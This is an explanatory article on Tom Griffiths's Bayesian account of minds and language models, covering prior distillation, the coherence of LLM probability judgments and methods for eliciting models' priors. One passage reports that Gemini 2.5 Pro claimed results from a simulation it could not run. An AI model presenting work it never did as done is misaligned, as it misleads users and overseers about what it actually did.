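# Tom Griffiths on probability judgments and models of people in large language models

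## Why Griffiths thinks Bayesian models still explain minds and machines

Tom Griffiths is a cognitive scientist who uses probability theory to explain how people think and, in recent years, to study artificial intelligence. He is a professor of psychology and computer science at Princeton University and has directed its Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence since 2024, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He edited *Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2024), a book on the approach, with Nick Chater and Joshua Tenenbaum.

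The Bayesian approach describes thinking as revising uncertain beliefs in light of evidence. In 1972 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people depart systematically from probability theory when they judge how likely events are, for instance by neglecting base rates. Interest in the approach revived in the late 1980s, when Roger Shepard and John Anderson asked what problem the mind faces in a given task and what an ideal solution would look like. Griffiths works in their tradition, and his laboratory now asks the same questions about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on text to predict the next token and usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

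### How a language model answers, and what Bayes' rule requires

An LLM is autoregressive, meaning it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on all the tokens before it. At every step, the network gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

A setting called temperature controls the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 makes them more even, at about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At a temperature of 0, by convention, the software always takes the most probable token. Above 0, each answer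 is a draw from a distribution, so the same question can get a different answer next time.

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a belief. For a hypothesis h and data d it reads

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

P(h) is the prior, the probability a reasoner gives to hypothesis h before seeing data d. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of d if h is true. The result, P(h | d), is the posterior, and P(d) only makes the posteriors sum to 1.

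Tenenbaum's "number game" illustrates the rule. A hidden program picks numbers from 1 to 100, and a player guesses which others it would pick. Suppose the player considers only two hypotheses, "multiples of 10" (10 numbers) and "even numbers" (50 numbers), and starts out thinking the second is four times as likely as the first. If the program picks at random from its set, each multiple of 10 has a 1/10 chance of being picked under the first hypothesis and a 1/50 chance under the second.

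| Numbers seen | "Multiples of 10" | "Even numbers" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 60, 80 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 60, 80, 10, 30 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Four numbers are enough to overturn the prior, even though all four fit both hypotheses. The narrower hypothesis ends up more probable because the numbers would be a strange coincidence under the broader one. People draw much the same conclusion from these numbers, and much of the appeal of Bayesian models of thought comes from inferences like this, which reach a strong conclusion from little evidence.

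### The argument from levels of analysis

Griffiths (2023) gave an early statement of his position in *Bayes in the age of intelligent machines*, a talk for Cambridge's computer science department. He developed it with Jian-Qiao Zhu, Erin Grant and R. Thomas McCoy in an article of the same title, published as a preprint in 2023 and in a psychology journal in 2024.

Griffiths and his three coauthors start from a challenge to Bayesian models. The great advances in machine learning over the previous decade came from larger neural networks and more data, and hardly at all from better Bayesian methods. Nobody built a grammar, a causal diagram or an explicit prior into GPT-4. If a machine can do without them, perhaps the mind can too, and Bayesian models of the mind seem outdated.

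Their answer relies on levels of analysis, a distinction drawn by the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure the system uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry it out. Marr used bird flight as an example. Someone who studies only feathers will never understand it, because the shape of a wing makes sense only in light of aerodynamics. Bayesian models belong to the computational level because they describe ideal solutions to problems of inference, while neural networks are proposals about procedures and parts. The success of one kind of model is therefore no evidence against the other.

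A Bayesian model and a neural network can describe a mind at different levels and still contradict each other. For the two accounts to agree, the network's procedure has to come close to the ideal Bayesian solution. Griffiths and his coauthors therefore need evidence that neural networks approximate Bayesian inference, and they offer several kinds.

The first concerns training. Training adjusts a network's weights, the strengths of its connections, so as to lower a loss function, which scores its errors. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the tokens that actually came next. Lowering it means finding weights w that raise P(data | w), and that is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The prior enters through weight decay, the common practice of shrinking every weight slightly at each step. In the simplest case this amounts to minimizing

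−log P(data | w) + λ‖w‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the shrinking. Up to a constant, this is the negative logarithm of P(data | w) × P(w), with P(w) a Gaussian, or bell curve, centered on zero. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because it keeps the weights close to where they began.

The mathematics is sound, but what it proves is limited. Ordinary training settles on a single set of weights, whereas full Bayesian inference would keep a probability for every set. A bell curve over millions of weights is also very different from the priors that psychologists care about, such as a preference for simple grammars. The authors respond that grammars and logical formulas in a Bayesian model are a convenient way to specify inductive biases and need not be a claim about what is in the head. Inductive biases are the factors other than data that lead a learner to favor one hypothesis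 over another. It remains to be shown that a network with only continuous weights can have the same biases.

### Distilling a prior into a network

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to build such a network. They began with a Bayesian model of formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". The model's prior gives high probability to languages with short rules. They sampled many languages from that prior, and strings from each language. They then used meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. In each of 25,000 rounds, they trained a copy of the network on one sampled language and tested it on new strings from that language. The procedure then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would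 learn better.

On 56 test languages, the resulting network needed about as few examples as a purely symbolic Bayesian learner by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi. A network of the same design with random starting weights needed roughly ten times as many. The distilled network took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took from one minute to seven days.

The distilled network was fast enough for McCoy and Griffiths to train it on 8.6 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, far too much for the Bayesian learner. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 19.66, only slightly better than the standard network's 19.75. It handled deeply nested phrases better, as its bias toward recursion would suggest. It was also more inclined to expect a sentence it had just seen, but that effect persisted when the researchers removed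 the ingredient they had thought responsible. They conclude that distillation works reliably on tasks like those in the meta-learning phase and less predictably on others.

Two later papers dispute what the network acquired from the Bayesian model. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) reasoned that if meta-learning transfers a prior, meta-learning on one language should work very badly, because the prior would assign all its probability to that language. They found that a single well-chosen language could help as much as 5,000. They think the network acquires useful mechanisms, such as a counter, rather than a preference for simplicity. The benefit disappeared when they switched to a network design that cannot count in the same way.

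In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) trained the network on each new language for more than the 6 to 15 passes that McCoy and Griffiths had allowed in the settings they examined. Error on unseen strings then rose, which would not normally happen with a Bayesian learner. They also objected to the original score because it covers only the 25 most frequent strings of a language. In one language, some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 training strings from this language, the network had a perfect score, yet it placed the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As. The Bayesian learner had found the rule and has no such limit. The longest training string had 16 As, so the network had generalized well beyond its training data without finding the rule.

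McCoy and Griffiths had confirmed that removing recursion from the prior hurt the network on languages that need recursion. That result fits their account and the mechanism account equally well. The practical finding that a network can learn from very few examples after this treatment still holds. The stronger claim that the network now carries the Bayesian model's prior is doubtful in this case.

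Other results are more encouraging. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, report success in getting networks to learn concepts rapidly. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, used a different form of meta-learning, in which the weights stay fixed while the network works through a new problem. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs, on 100,000 rounds of the number game generated by Tenenbaum's Bayesian model. On new sets of numbers, its predictions correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.997, so a network can reproduce Bayesian inference almost exactly, at least on this task.

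### From modeling people to modeling machines

Griffiths and his co-authors' second claim, which matters more for the study of LLMs, is that researchers can borrow methods from psychology. Companies often keep the inner workings of their models secret, and even an open model is very hard to interpret. Researchers therefore have to make sense of a complicated system from its behavior, as psychologists have always done with people. Griffiths and his co-authors propose working out the ideal solution to the problem a model faces, comparing the model's behavior with it, and inferring from the comparison what prior the model seems to have.

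Griffiths's slides for *Bayes in the age of intelligent machines* describe training an LLM on text as learning a probability distribution, and prompting it as conditioning that distribution on what the user wrote. The slides also cover a simpler case, in which his group fitted an explicit prior over mathematical functions to the behavior of small networks. Deeper networks favored functions that vary more rapidly, and knowing this helped the researchers choose a network to suit a given dataset. The article itself reports early results on the priors behind GPT-4's everyday predictions and on its higher accuracy when the correct answer is a probable piece of text.

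### What would count against it?

A Bayesian modeler with enough freedom to choose the prior and the likelihood can fit almost any behavior. The article adds to this freedom by suggesting that systematic departures from the Bayesian ideal might be explained as approximate Bayesian inference under limited resources. Both agreement with the ideal and systematic departures from it can then be taken as support for the theory, so it is hard to see what observation could count against it.

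The article cites a study that illustrates the difficulty, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). It examined in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. The researchers trained small transformers on regression problems. Each problem had a hidden rule of eight numbers, drawn from a fixed pool, and the network had to predict values from up to 16 noisy examples. With a pool of up to about 64 rules, the network behaved like a Bayesian whose prior contained only those rules, and it failed on new ones. With larger pools it departed from that ideal. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, further training data made it better at rules it had not been trained on.

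"Non-Bayesian" in the title means non-Bayesian with respect to the training pool. Above the threshold, the network's predictions closely matched those of a different Bayesian predictor, one with a Gaussian prior over all possible rules. This result contradicts the theory that a model's prior is its training distribution. The training objective rewards the network for matching the prior over the pool, so the theory predicts that it will, but it did not. A defender can still say that Bayes wins either way, but *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers a more useful defense. It treats the network as moving between the two Bayesian solutions according to a trade-off between error and complexity. It uses that trade-off to predict how behavior changes with the variety of tasks and the amount of training, so experiments can show whether it is wrong about where the change happens.

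Connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units, have an older complaint. James McClelland and six colleagues made it in *Letting structure emerge* (2010), which Griffiths and his co-authors recommend as a critique. As Lake and colleagues summarize the position, the rules and grammars of Bayesian models are at best approximate descriptions of what emerges from many small interactions. If so, starting from an ideal solution over neat hypotheses may mean starting from the wrong hypotheses. Distinguishing between levels of analysis does not answer this complaint, which accepts that computational-level descriptions exist but questions whether the Bayesian one is accurate. The evidence for counters in McCoy and Griffiths's network gives the complaint some support. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) raises a different challenge, arguing that a meta-learned network can capture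 any behavior a Bayesian model can, and can also handle problems where exact Bayesian inference is impractical. The Bayesian model still has one clear advantage, which is that a person can read its assumptions directly.

The most direct test on language models is *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026). In its task, an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds. The simulated user has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, and reveals the preferred flight after each round. The researchers compared the recommendations of an exact Bayesian program with those of three versions of Gemma-2 9B, a small open model: the original, one trained further on the program's recommendations, and one trained further on the user's true choices. The original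 matched the program at close to the chance rate of one in three. The version trained on true choices matched it 69% of the time, and the version trained on the program's recommendations 84%.

The researchers then used simple readouts to recover an estimate of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both retrained versions. When they replaced that estimate with another, the Bayes-trained version changed or kept its recommendation as the new estimate required with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The other version scored 0.52, not far from chance. They also fed each version's decoded beliefs into the explicit formula for choosing a flight, which raised agreement with the Bayesian program by only 2 points for the Bayes-trained version but by 9 points for the other. The other version evidently held information that it didn't use in its recommendations. Even so, Tsvilodub and colleagues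 judge the Bayes-trained version "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker", because its beliefs were imperfect and only partly drove its choices.

For Griffiths, the result shows both the value and the limits of the Bayesian approach. The researchers used Bayes' rule to decide which quantities to look for inside the network, and they found them, which is how a computational-level theory is supposed to guide work at the lower levels. But a wrong recommendation can come from a bad belief or from bad use of a good one, and the researchers could not tell which from behavior alone. Anyone who studies a closed commercial model by its answers has the same problem. The experiment covers one well-defined task, and its main results come from one small model from 2024, so its numbers should not be assumed to hold for today's strongest systems.

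The best reply to the charge of unfalsifiability is to use the ideal Bayesian solution as a standard of comparison, rather than treating "the mind is Bayesian" or "the model is Bayesian" as the hypothesis. A standard cannot be refuted, but its usefulness depends on the predictions it yields. The number game is a fair example. Lake and colleagues compared models with human judgments on 51 sets of numbers held back for testing. Tenenbaum's Bayesian model correlated with people's judgments at 0.66. A network trained only on human answers reached 0.54, and a network that first imitated the Bayesian model and then trained on human answers reached 0.81. Imitating the Bayesian model clearly helped, and so did the further training on human answers. Given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigns more than half its probability to "multiples of 6", a pattern most people miss or find less compelling. Measured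 by average size of error, the network trained only on human answers was closer to people than the Bayesian model was.

The reply holds only if researchers fix the adjustable parts of a model beforehand. A prior should come from measured frequencies in the world or from a separate experiment, and an explanation based on limited resources should predict how errors shrink as resources grow. Probability judgments leave researchers less freedom to adjust the model than most behavior does, because the probabilities a reasoner assigns to rain and to no rain must sum to 1 whatever the prior. People break such rules in regular ways, and in the Bayesian Sampler model these errors come from reasoning with only a few mental samples. The same rules apply to the probabilities an LLM states.

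## Whether language models' probability judgments obey the rules of probability

A set of probability judgments is coherent if they agree with one another under the rules of probability, and accurate if they match how often things actually happen. Accurate judgments are always coherent, but someone who gives a fair coin a 0.6 chance of heads and a 0.4 chance of tails is coherent and still wrong. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew proved in 2010 that for any incoherent set of judgments there is a coherent set closer to the truth. Coherence is easier to check than accuracy, because a researcher doesn't need to know the right answers and can ask about events that haven't happened yet.

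### The 2024 experiment

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested whether four models' probability judgments obey the rules of probability. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo and the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. Zhu and Griffiths wrote 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs described the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The other twelve, which they called political, described developments by 2025, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union.

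For each pair of events, A and B, they asked the model separately for the probability of A, B, both, A without B, B without A, and at least one of the two. They instructed the model to reply with only a number between 0 and 1. They used temperatures of 0 and 1, asking each question five times at temperature 1.

They then combined the answers into probabilistic identities, which are sums of probabilities of related events that must equal zero if the judgments are coherent. Two of the eight identities are

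Z1 = P(A) + P(B) − P(A∩B) − P(A∪B)

Z3 = P(A) + P(B∩¬A) − P(A∪B),

where ∩ means "and", ∪ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Z1 is zero because P(A) + P(B) counts the overlap twice. Z3 is zero because "A or B" happens either when A does or when B does without A.

Psychologists had already tested these identities on people and found a regular pattern. Z1 and Z2, which have equal numbers of plus and minus terms, average about zero. Z3 to Z6 have one more plus term than minus terms and average above zero. Z7 and Z8 have two more and average about twice as high as Z3 to Z6.

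All four language models' answers followed the same pattern. Within each family, the larger model's sums were closer to zero, but no model was fully coherent. Repeated answers to the same question also varied as people's do, most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. In the first version of the paper, Zhu and Griffiths also said that a lower temperature brought the sums closer to zero. They dropped that claim in the revised version but kept the one about model size.

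### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu had already helped to develop an explanation of the human pattern in *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020). In this model, people judge a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases and counting how often the event occurs in them. A small count can be badly misleading. From the count alone, someone who remembers only one throw at a coconut, which hit, would have to conclude that hitting it is certain. The model assumes that people sensibly adjust the count using a prior, a Beta(β, β) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5 and pulls judgments more strongly toward 0.5 as β grows.

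If the event occurs in S of N imagined cases, Bayes' rule turns this prior into a Beta(β + S, β + N − S) distribution, whose mean is (S + β)/(N + 2β). The effect is the same as adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the count. With β = 1, one hit in one throw gives 2/3 instead of 1. If θ is the probability that the person's underlying beliefs give to the event, S will be Nθ on average, so the average judgment is

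(Nθ + β)/(N + 2β).

The following example takes N = 10 and β = 1, with underlying beliefs that are perfectly coherent.

| Event | Underlying probability | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6/12 = 0.500 |
| B | 0.3 | 4/12 = 0.333 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 2/12 = 0.167 |
| A without B | 0.4 | 5/12 = 0.417 |
| B without A | 0.2 | 3/12 = 0.250 |
| A or B | 0.7 | 8/12 = 0.667 |

Z3 is now (6 + 3 − 8)/12, or 1/12, instead of 0. Each judgment is θ multiplied by N/(N + 2β), plus a constant β/(N + 2β), which is 1/12 here. The θ parts cancel in every identity because the underlying beliefs are coherent. Each plus term adds the constant and each minus term subtracts it, so an identity with one more plus term than minus terms, like Z3, comes to 1/12. Z1 has two of each, which gives (6 + 4 − 2 − 8)/12 = 0. An identity with two more plus terms than minus terms, such as P(A∩B) + P(A∩¬B) + P(B∩¬A) −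 P(A∪B), comes to 2/12.

By the same arithmetic, an event and its complement should still sum to 1 on average:

(Nθ + β)/(N + 2β) + (N(1 − θ) + β)/(N + 2β) = 1.

The constant raises the judged probability of the less probable of the two by exactly as much as it lowers the other. A single pair of judgments may still not sum to 1, because each uses a new set of imagined cases. The model also predicts that repeated judgments have a variance of Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)². In this example, the standard deviation is 0.13 when θ is 0.5 and 0.08 when it is 0.9. Raising N reduces both the variance and the incoherence, so on this theory a larger language model behaves like a person who draws more samples.

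On this account, hedging makes probability judgments incoherent but more accurate on average when the judge has few samples and the prior is roughly right. To find a realistic prior, Zhu and colleagues looked at the words for probability in a large collection of British English. The best fit was β = 0.27, which gives a fairly weak pull toward the middle.

### A rival that predicts the same averages

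Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain the human pattern without any prior. In their "probability theory plus noise" model, a person counts remembered cases but misreads each one with a small probability d. An event that never happened then gets some false positives, and one that always happened gets some false negatives. The average judgment is

(1 − 2d)θ + d.

If d equals β/(N + 2β), this is the same formula as the Bayesian Sampler's. A misreading rate of 1/12 would reproduce every number in the example above, including the zero for Z1. Zhu and colleagues interpret the shift toward 1/2 as a rational hedge, while Costello and Watts interpret it as error.

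The noise model and the Bayesian Sampler do make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given ice. The noise model divides one noisy count by another, whereas the Bayesian Sampler treats a conditional probability like any other. In two experiments with people, Zhu and colleagues found that the Bayesian Sampler described average judgments better. Zhu and Griffiths did not ask the language models for conditional probabilities, and they acknowledge that their data do not distinguish the two theories. The variance of repeated answers doesn't distinguish them either. The simplest noise model predicts the same variance for every event, contrary to what they observed. But if the person reads only a random sample of memories, the noise model also predicts that variance peaks near 0.5.

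The identities cannot single out either theory, because any process whose average answer is a straight-line function of coherent beliefs will produce sums in the ratio 0 to 1 to 2. The extreme case is a respondent who answers 0.5 to everything, for whom Z1 is 0, Z3 is 0.5 and Z7 is 1. Zhu and Griffiths raise this case and reply that neither people nor language models give one fixed answer. But a weak model could still mostly give answers near some middling number, largely regardless of the question. The pattern in the variance is also weaker evidence than it looks, because answers confined between 0 and 1 cannot vary much if their average is close to either end. It is safe to conclude that these models' stated probabilities were pulled toward the middle, less so in the larger models.

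### From next-word prediction to Bayesian inference

Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler for a theoretical reason. They argue that a system trained to predict the next word is implicitly doing Bayesian inference, and they rely on a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. It concerns exchangeable sequences, in which the order of the items makes no difference to their probability, as with repeated flips of one coin. Predicting such a sequence is equivalent to estimating a hidden quantity θ, such as the coin's bias, and averaging over its possible values:

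p(next item | items so far) = ∫ p(next item | θ) p(θ | items so far) dθ.

Zhu and Griffiths let the "items so far" be the words of the question, the "next item" be the number the model gives as its answer, and θ be the underlying probability of the event. They assume that this number equals θ, so the model's most probable answer is the mode of the posterior over θ. They then replace the mode with the mean, which gives an expression of the same form as the Bayesian Sampler's.

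Each step is open to objection. The words of a question are not exchangeable, since "A without B" and "B without A" contain the same words but have different meanings. Zhu and Griffiths concede in a footnote that exchangeability may fail for tokens, but defend the assumption as a useful approximation at the level of meaning.

Replacing the posterior's mode with its mean weakens the argument, because it introduces the shrinkage that the argument was meant to explain. Suppose β = 1 and the event occurs in one of ten samples. The posterior mean is 2/12, or 0.167, but the mode is 0.1, the same as the event's frequency in the sample. When β = 1, the mode always equals the sample frequency, and sample frequencies satisfy every identity on average. Using the mean can be defended at a temperature of 1, because answers drawn at random from the posterior average out to its mean. But the incoherence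 also appeared at a temperature of 0, where answers are not drawn at random.

A more basic problem is that de Finetti's theorem does not imply that a language model applies the same generic prior afresh to each question, which is what makes the Bayesian Sampler incoherent. A reasoner with a single prior over all the combinations of A and B would give coherent answers, because averages over one distribution always add up correctly.

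Zhu and Griffiths also write that the consistency of the pattern across four models "strongly implies" that it is inherent in autoregressive models. But all four models were autoregressive, so the experiment had no other kind of model to compare them with. The models had also learned from text by people, who make the same errors, and imitation would explain the resemblance at least as well. Zhu and Griffiths call the link a conjecture, which is as much as the evidence supports. They also suggest that correcting the incoherence in a model's probabilities might improve them. This suggestion does not depend on the conjecture, and Griffiths's group later tried to extract coherent probabilities from a model's internal representations.

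### How newer models do

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) is the closest thing to a retest on a newer model. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, Huang and colleagues asked people for 78 probabilities each about whether Trump or Biden would win particular states, alone and in combination. Imannezhad and her coauthors put the same questions to GPT-5 once for each of 553 participants, telling it to answer as someone of that participant's age, gender, education and home state.

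| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap from 1 when adding the two candidates' chances in a state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average gap from 1 when adding all four outcomes for two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "A and B" judged more probable than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" judged less probable than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

The second row bears most directly on the 2024 finding. Under the Bayesian Sampler, the probabilities of the four outcomes should add up to more than 1 by 2β/(N + 2β), the same excess as in an identity with two surplus terms. GPT-5 showed almost no excess. The human excess is too large to fit the theory easily, because even a person who drew no samples and answered 0.5 four times would give a total of only 2. Huang and colleagues found that a rival model, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory, predicted the human answers better than the Bayesian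 Sampler did.

GPT-5 still broke the rules for "and" and "or" in almost a fifth of cases, and the rates of the two kinds of error had a correlation of 0.97 across the simulated participants. Imannezhad and colleagues see a resemblance to an early quantum model of judgment, though they warn that the low error rates may have produced the correlation. A simpler explanation is that the two errors must occur together if Z1 is zero, meaning that P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). For example, if the judgment of "A and B" exceeds P(A) by 0.05, the judgment of "A or B" must fall 0.05 short of P(B).

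GPT-5's training data presumably included the result of the 2020 election, so the researchers repeated the test with 100 of the simulated participants and the 2028 election. The error rates fell further, to 12.9% and 14.7%. A more serious concern is that GPT-5 had its previous seven answers in its context, and questions about the same two states came close together. Its answers may have been coherent partly because it could check them against earlier ones.

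In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each seem fair by someone's stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss. For example, a person who gives two exclusive and exhaustive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of tickets that will return exactly 1. The researchers built 30 scenarios from forecasting questions and tested three rules: the same event described in different words must get the same probability, the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive alternatives must sum to 1, and a narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it.

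When Filbry and colleagues asked the related questions in separate chats, as Zhu and Griffiths had done, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B broke most of the rules in more than half the scenarios. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. These rates count violations but don't measure their size, because a Dutch book exists however small the inconsistency. They conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no set of beliefs that lasts from one chat to the next.

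Their tests of belief updating suggest that it also matters whether the model can reason before it answers. In one task, the model received a prior over invented proteins, the exact formulas for some laboratory measurements, and a result. In an example with four equally probable proteins, the correct posterior for the leading candidate was 0.967. Gemma answered 0.643 when it had to respond immediately and 0.967 when it could reason first. In a harder version with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of a simulation it had no way to run, and gave 85% to a protein that should have received 26%. Once it could execute code, it gave that protein 27%. The 2024 models had to reply with only a number, so Zhu and Griffiths measured something like a snap judgment.

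Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models room to reason but put every question in a separate call. His test is the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z),

where z runs over the possible states of something the model has to infer. One item asks whether a textile plant will close, given reports from several sources and their track records. The hidden matter is whether one source, a gazette, is careful or careless. The correct chance that it is careful is 0.258, and the plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. Together these give 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which should match the answer to the direct question.

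Potash measures the mismatch, or residual, in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. A residual can arise because the answers shift with the phrasing or because the beliefs themselves conflict. To separate the two, he asked some questions in three wordings and used the scatter across them to estimate the variance due to rewording. He then squared the average residual for each case and subtracted a third of that variance, because averaging three wordings leaves that much noise. The square root of the mean result across cases is the persistent incoherence.

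| Model | Mean residual | Persistent incoherence | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The two best models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but averaging over several wordings would remove most of GLM's and leave much of Gemini's. The estimates of this persistent error are based on only 83 cases and have wide margins of error. Opus's estimate is zero, but its interval runs from 0 to 0.14, so the result doesn't show that Opus is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol. All seven models did well when the item stated every number and the task was close to arithmetic. They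 did worst when they had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers and combine several linked claims. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence.

These results do not replicate the 2024 experiment, and they cannot show whether the pattern it found has disappeared. If a model's answers followed the Bayesian Sampler with N = 10 and β = 1, Z3 would be off by 1/12, but on the textile item the model would answer 0.339 directly and 0.330 by way of the gazette, a residual of only 0.04. The shrinkage affects both routes almost equally, so Potash's test barely detects it. The deviations the test did detect varied from item to item, and the small overall biases differed in direction between models, unlike the uniform bias of 2024.

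Because every item has a known answer, Potash could also check whether incoherence is a sign of error. In all seven models, larger residuals went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Part of this correlation is automatic, since two answers that disagree cannot both be right. But the residual is not a general guide to which answer is wrong. When the two were far apart, the recombined answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but in only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

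## Estimating the prior beliefs and probabilities inside a model

The probabilities an LLM gives can be incoherent and can change with the wording of the question, so researchers cannot measure its beliefs simply by asking. Griffiths's laboratory has tried to infer the prior that would best explain a model's answers. It has also looked for information about those beliefs inside the network.

### Guessing a total from a part

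In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict a total from a single observation, such as how long a man will live given his present age. Griffiths's laboratory later gave GPT-4 the same task. Suppose something has lasted t so far and will last T in all. If an observer is equally likely to encounter it at any point, the likelihood of t is 1/T for any T ≥ t. The posterior is proportional to this likelihood times the prior on T, and the observer's best guess is the median of the posterior.

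An observer with no idea of the scale involved has a prior proportional to 1/T. The chance that the total exceeds some value x is then t/x, which is one half when x = 2t, so the best guess is double what has passed. With a power-law prior, proportional to T^−γ, the chance becomes (t/x)^γ and the best guess is

2^(1/γ) × t,

or about 1.78t when γ is 1.2. A bell-shaped prior leads to a different pattern. If life spans average 78.9 years with a standard deviation of 9.46, the best guess is about 78 for a man of 18 and about 89 for a man of 85. The pattern of guesses therefore reveals the prior.

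Those life-span figures best fitted GPT-4's guesses. Its guesses for film running times fitted a bell curve with a mean of 111 minutes and a standard deviation of 37, and its guesses for film grosses fitted a power law with an exponent of about 1.2. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had absorbed many everyday distributions much as people do. But the human study had been public since 2006 and may have been in GPT-4's training data. The researchers also had to choose the family of curves, so a fitted bell curve doesn't show that the model's expectations are bell-shaped.

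### Turning each answer into the next question

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, estimated GPT-4's priors without assuming their shape. They told GPT-4 a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted life span and put it into a fresh prompt. For each task they ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at a temperature of 1.

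If the learner is Bayesian and draws each answer at random from its posterior, the chain gradually forgets its starting point and settles on the prior. Suppose a learner gives hypothesis A a prior of 0.8 and hypothesis B a prior of 0.2, and a certain signal appears a quarter of the time under A and three quarters of the time under B. A chain that starts at B will be at A with probability 0.66 after one round, 0.78 after two and 0.80 after three or four. It stays there because

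Σ p(h | d) p(d) = p(h),

where the sum runs over all possible data d. Averaged over the data that the learner itself expects, the posterior is the prior.

The guarantee depends on the learner behaving this way. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) credits Ren and colleagues with a proof that the guarantee also holds for LLMs if in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. Zhu and Griffiths name the same condition as their key assumption.

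They began with tasks that psychologists had used to measure human priors. For six everyday quantities, including poem lengths and cake baking times, GPT-4's priors peaked in about the same places as people's. People overestimate how long the pharaohs reigned, but GPT-4 gave more appropriate answers. In another task, GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein turns a gene on or off, and its priors again looked like human ones. They made all these comparisons by eye because the human data were available only as published figures.

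Zhu and Griffiths also used the recovered priors to predict a separate set of GPT-4's judgments about genes. The recovered priors were only a little more useful for this than a uniform prior. For proteins that turn a gene on, predictions from the recovered prior correlated with GPT-4's judgments at 0.86, against 0.85 for the uniform prior. For proteins that turn a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior had a slightly larger typical error (0.27 against 0.26).

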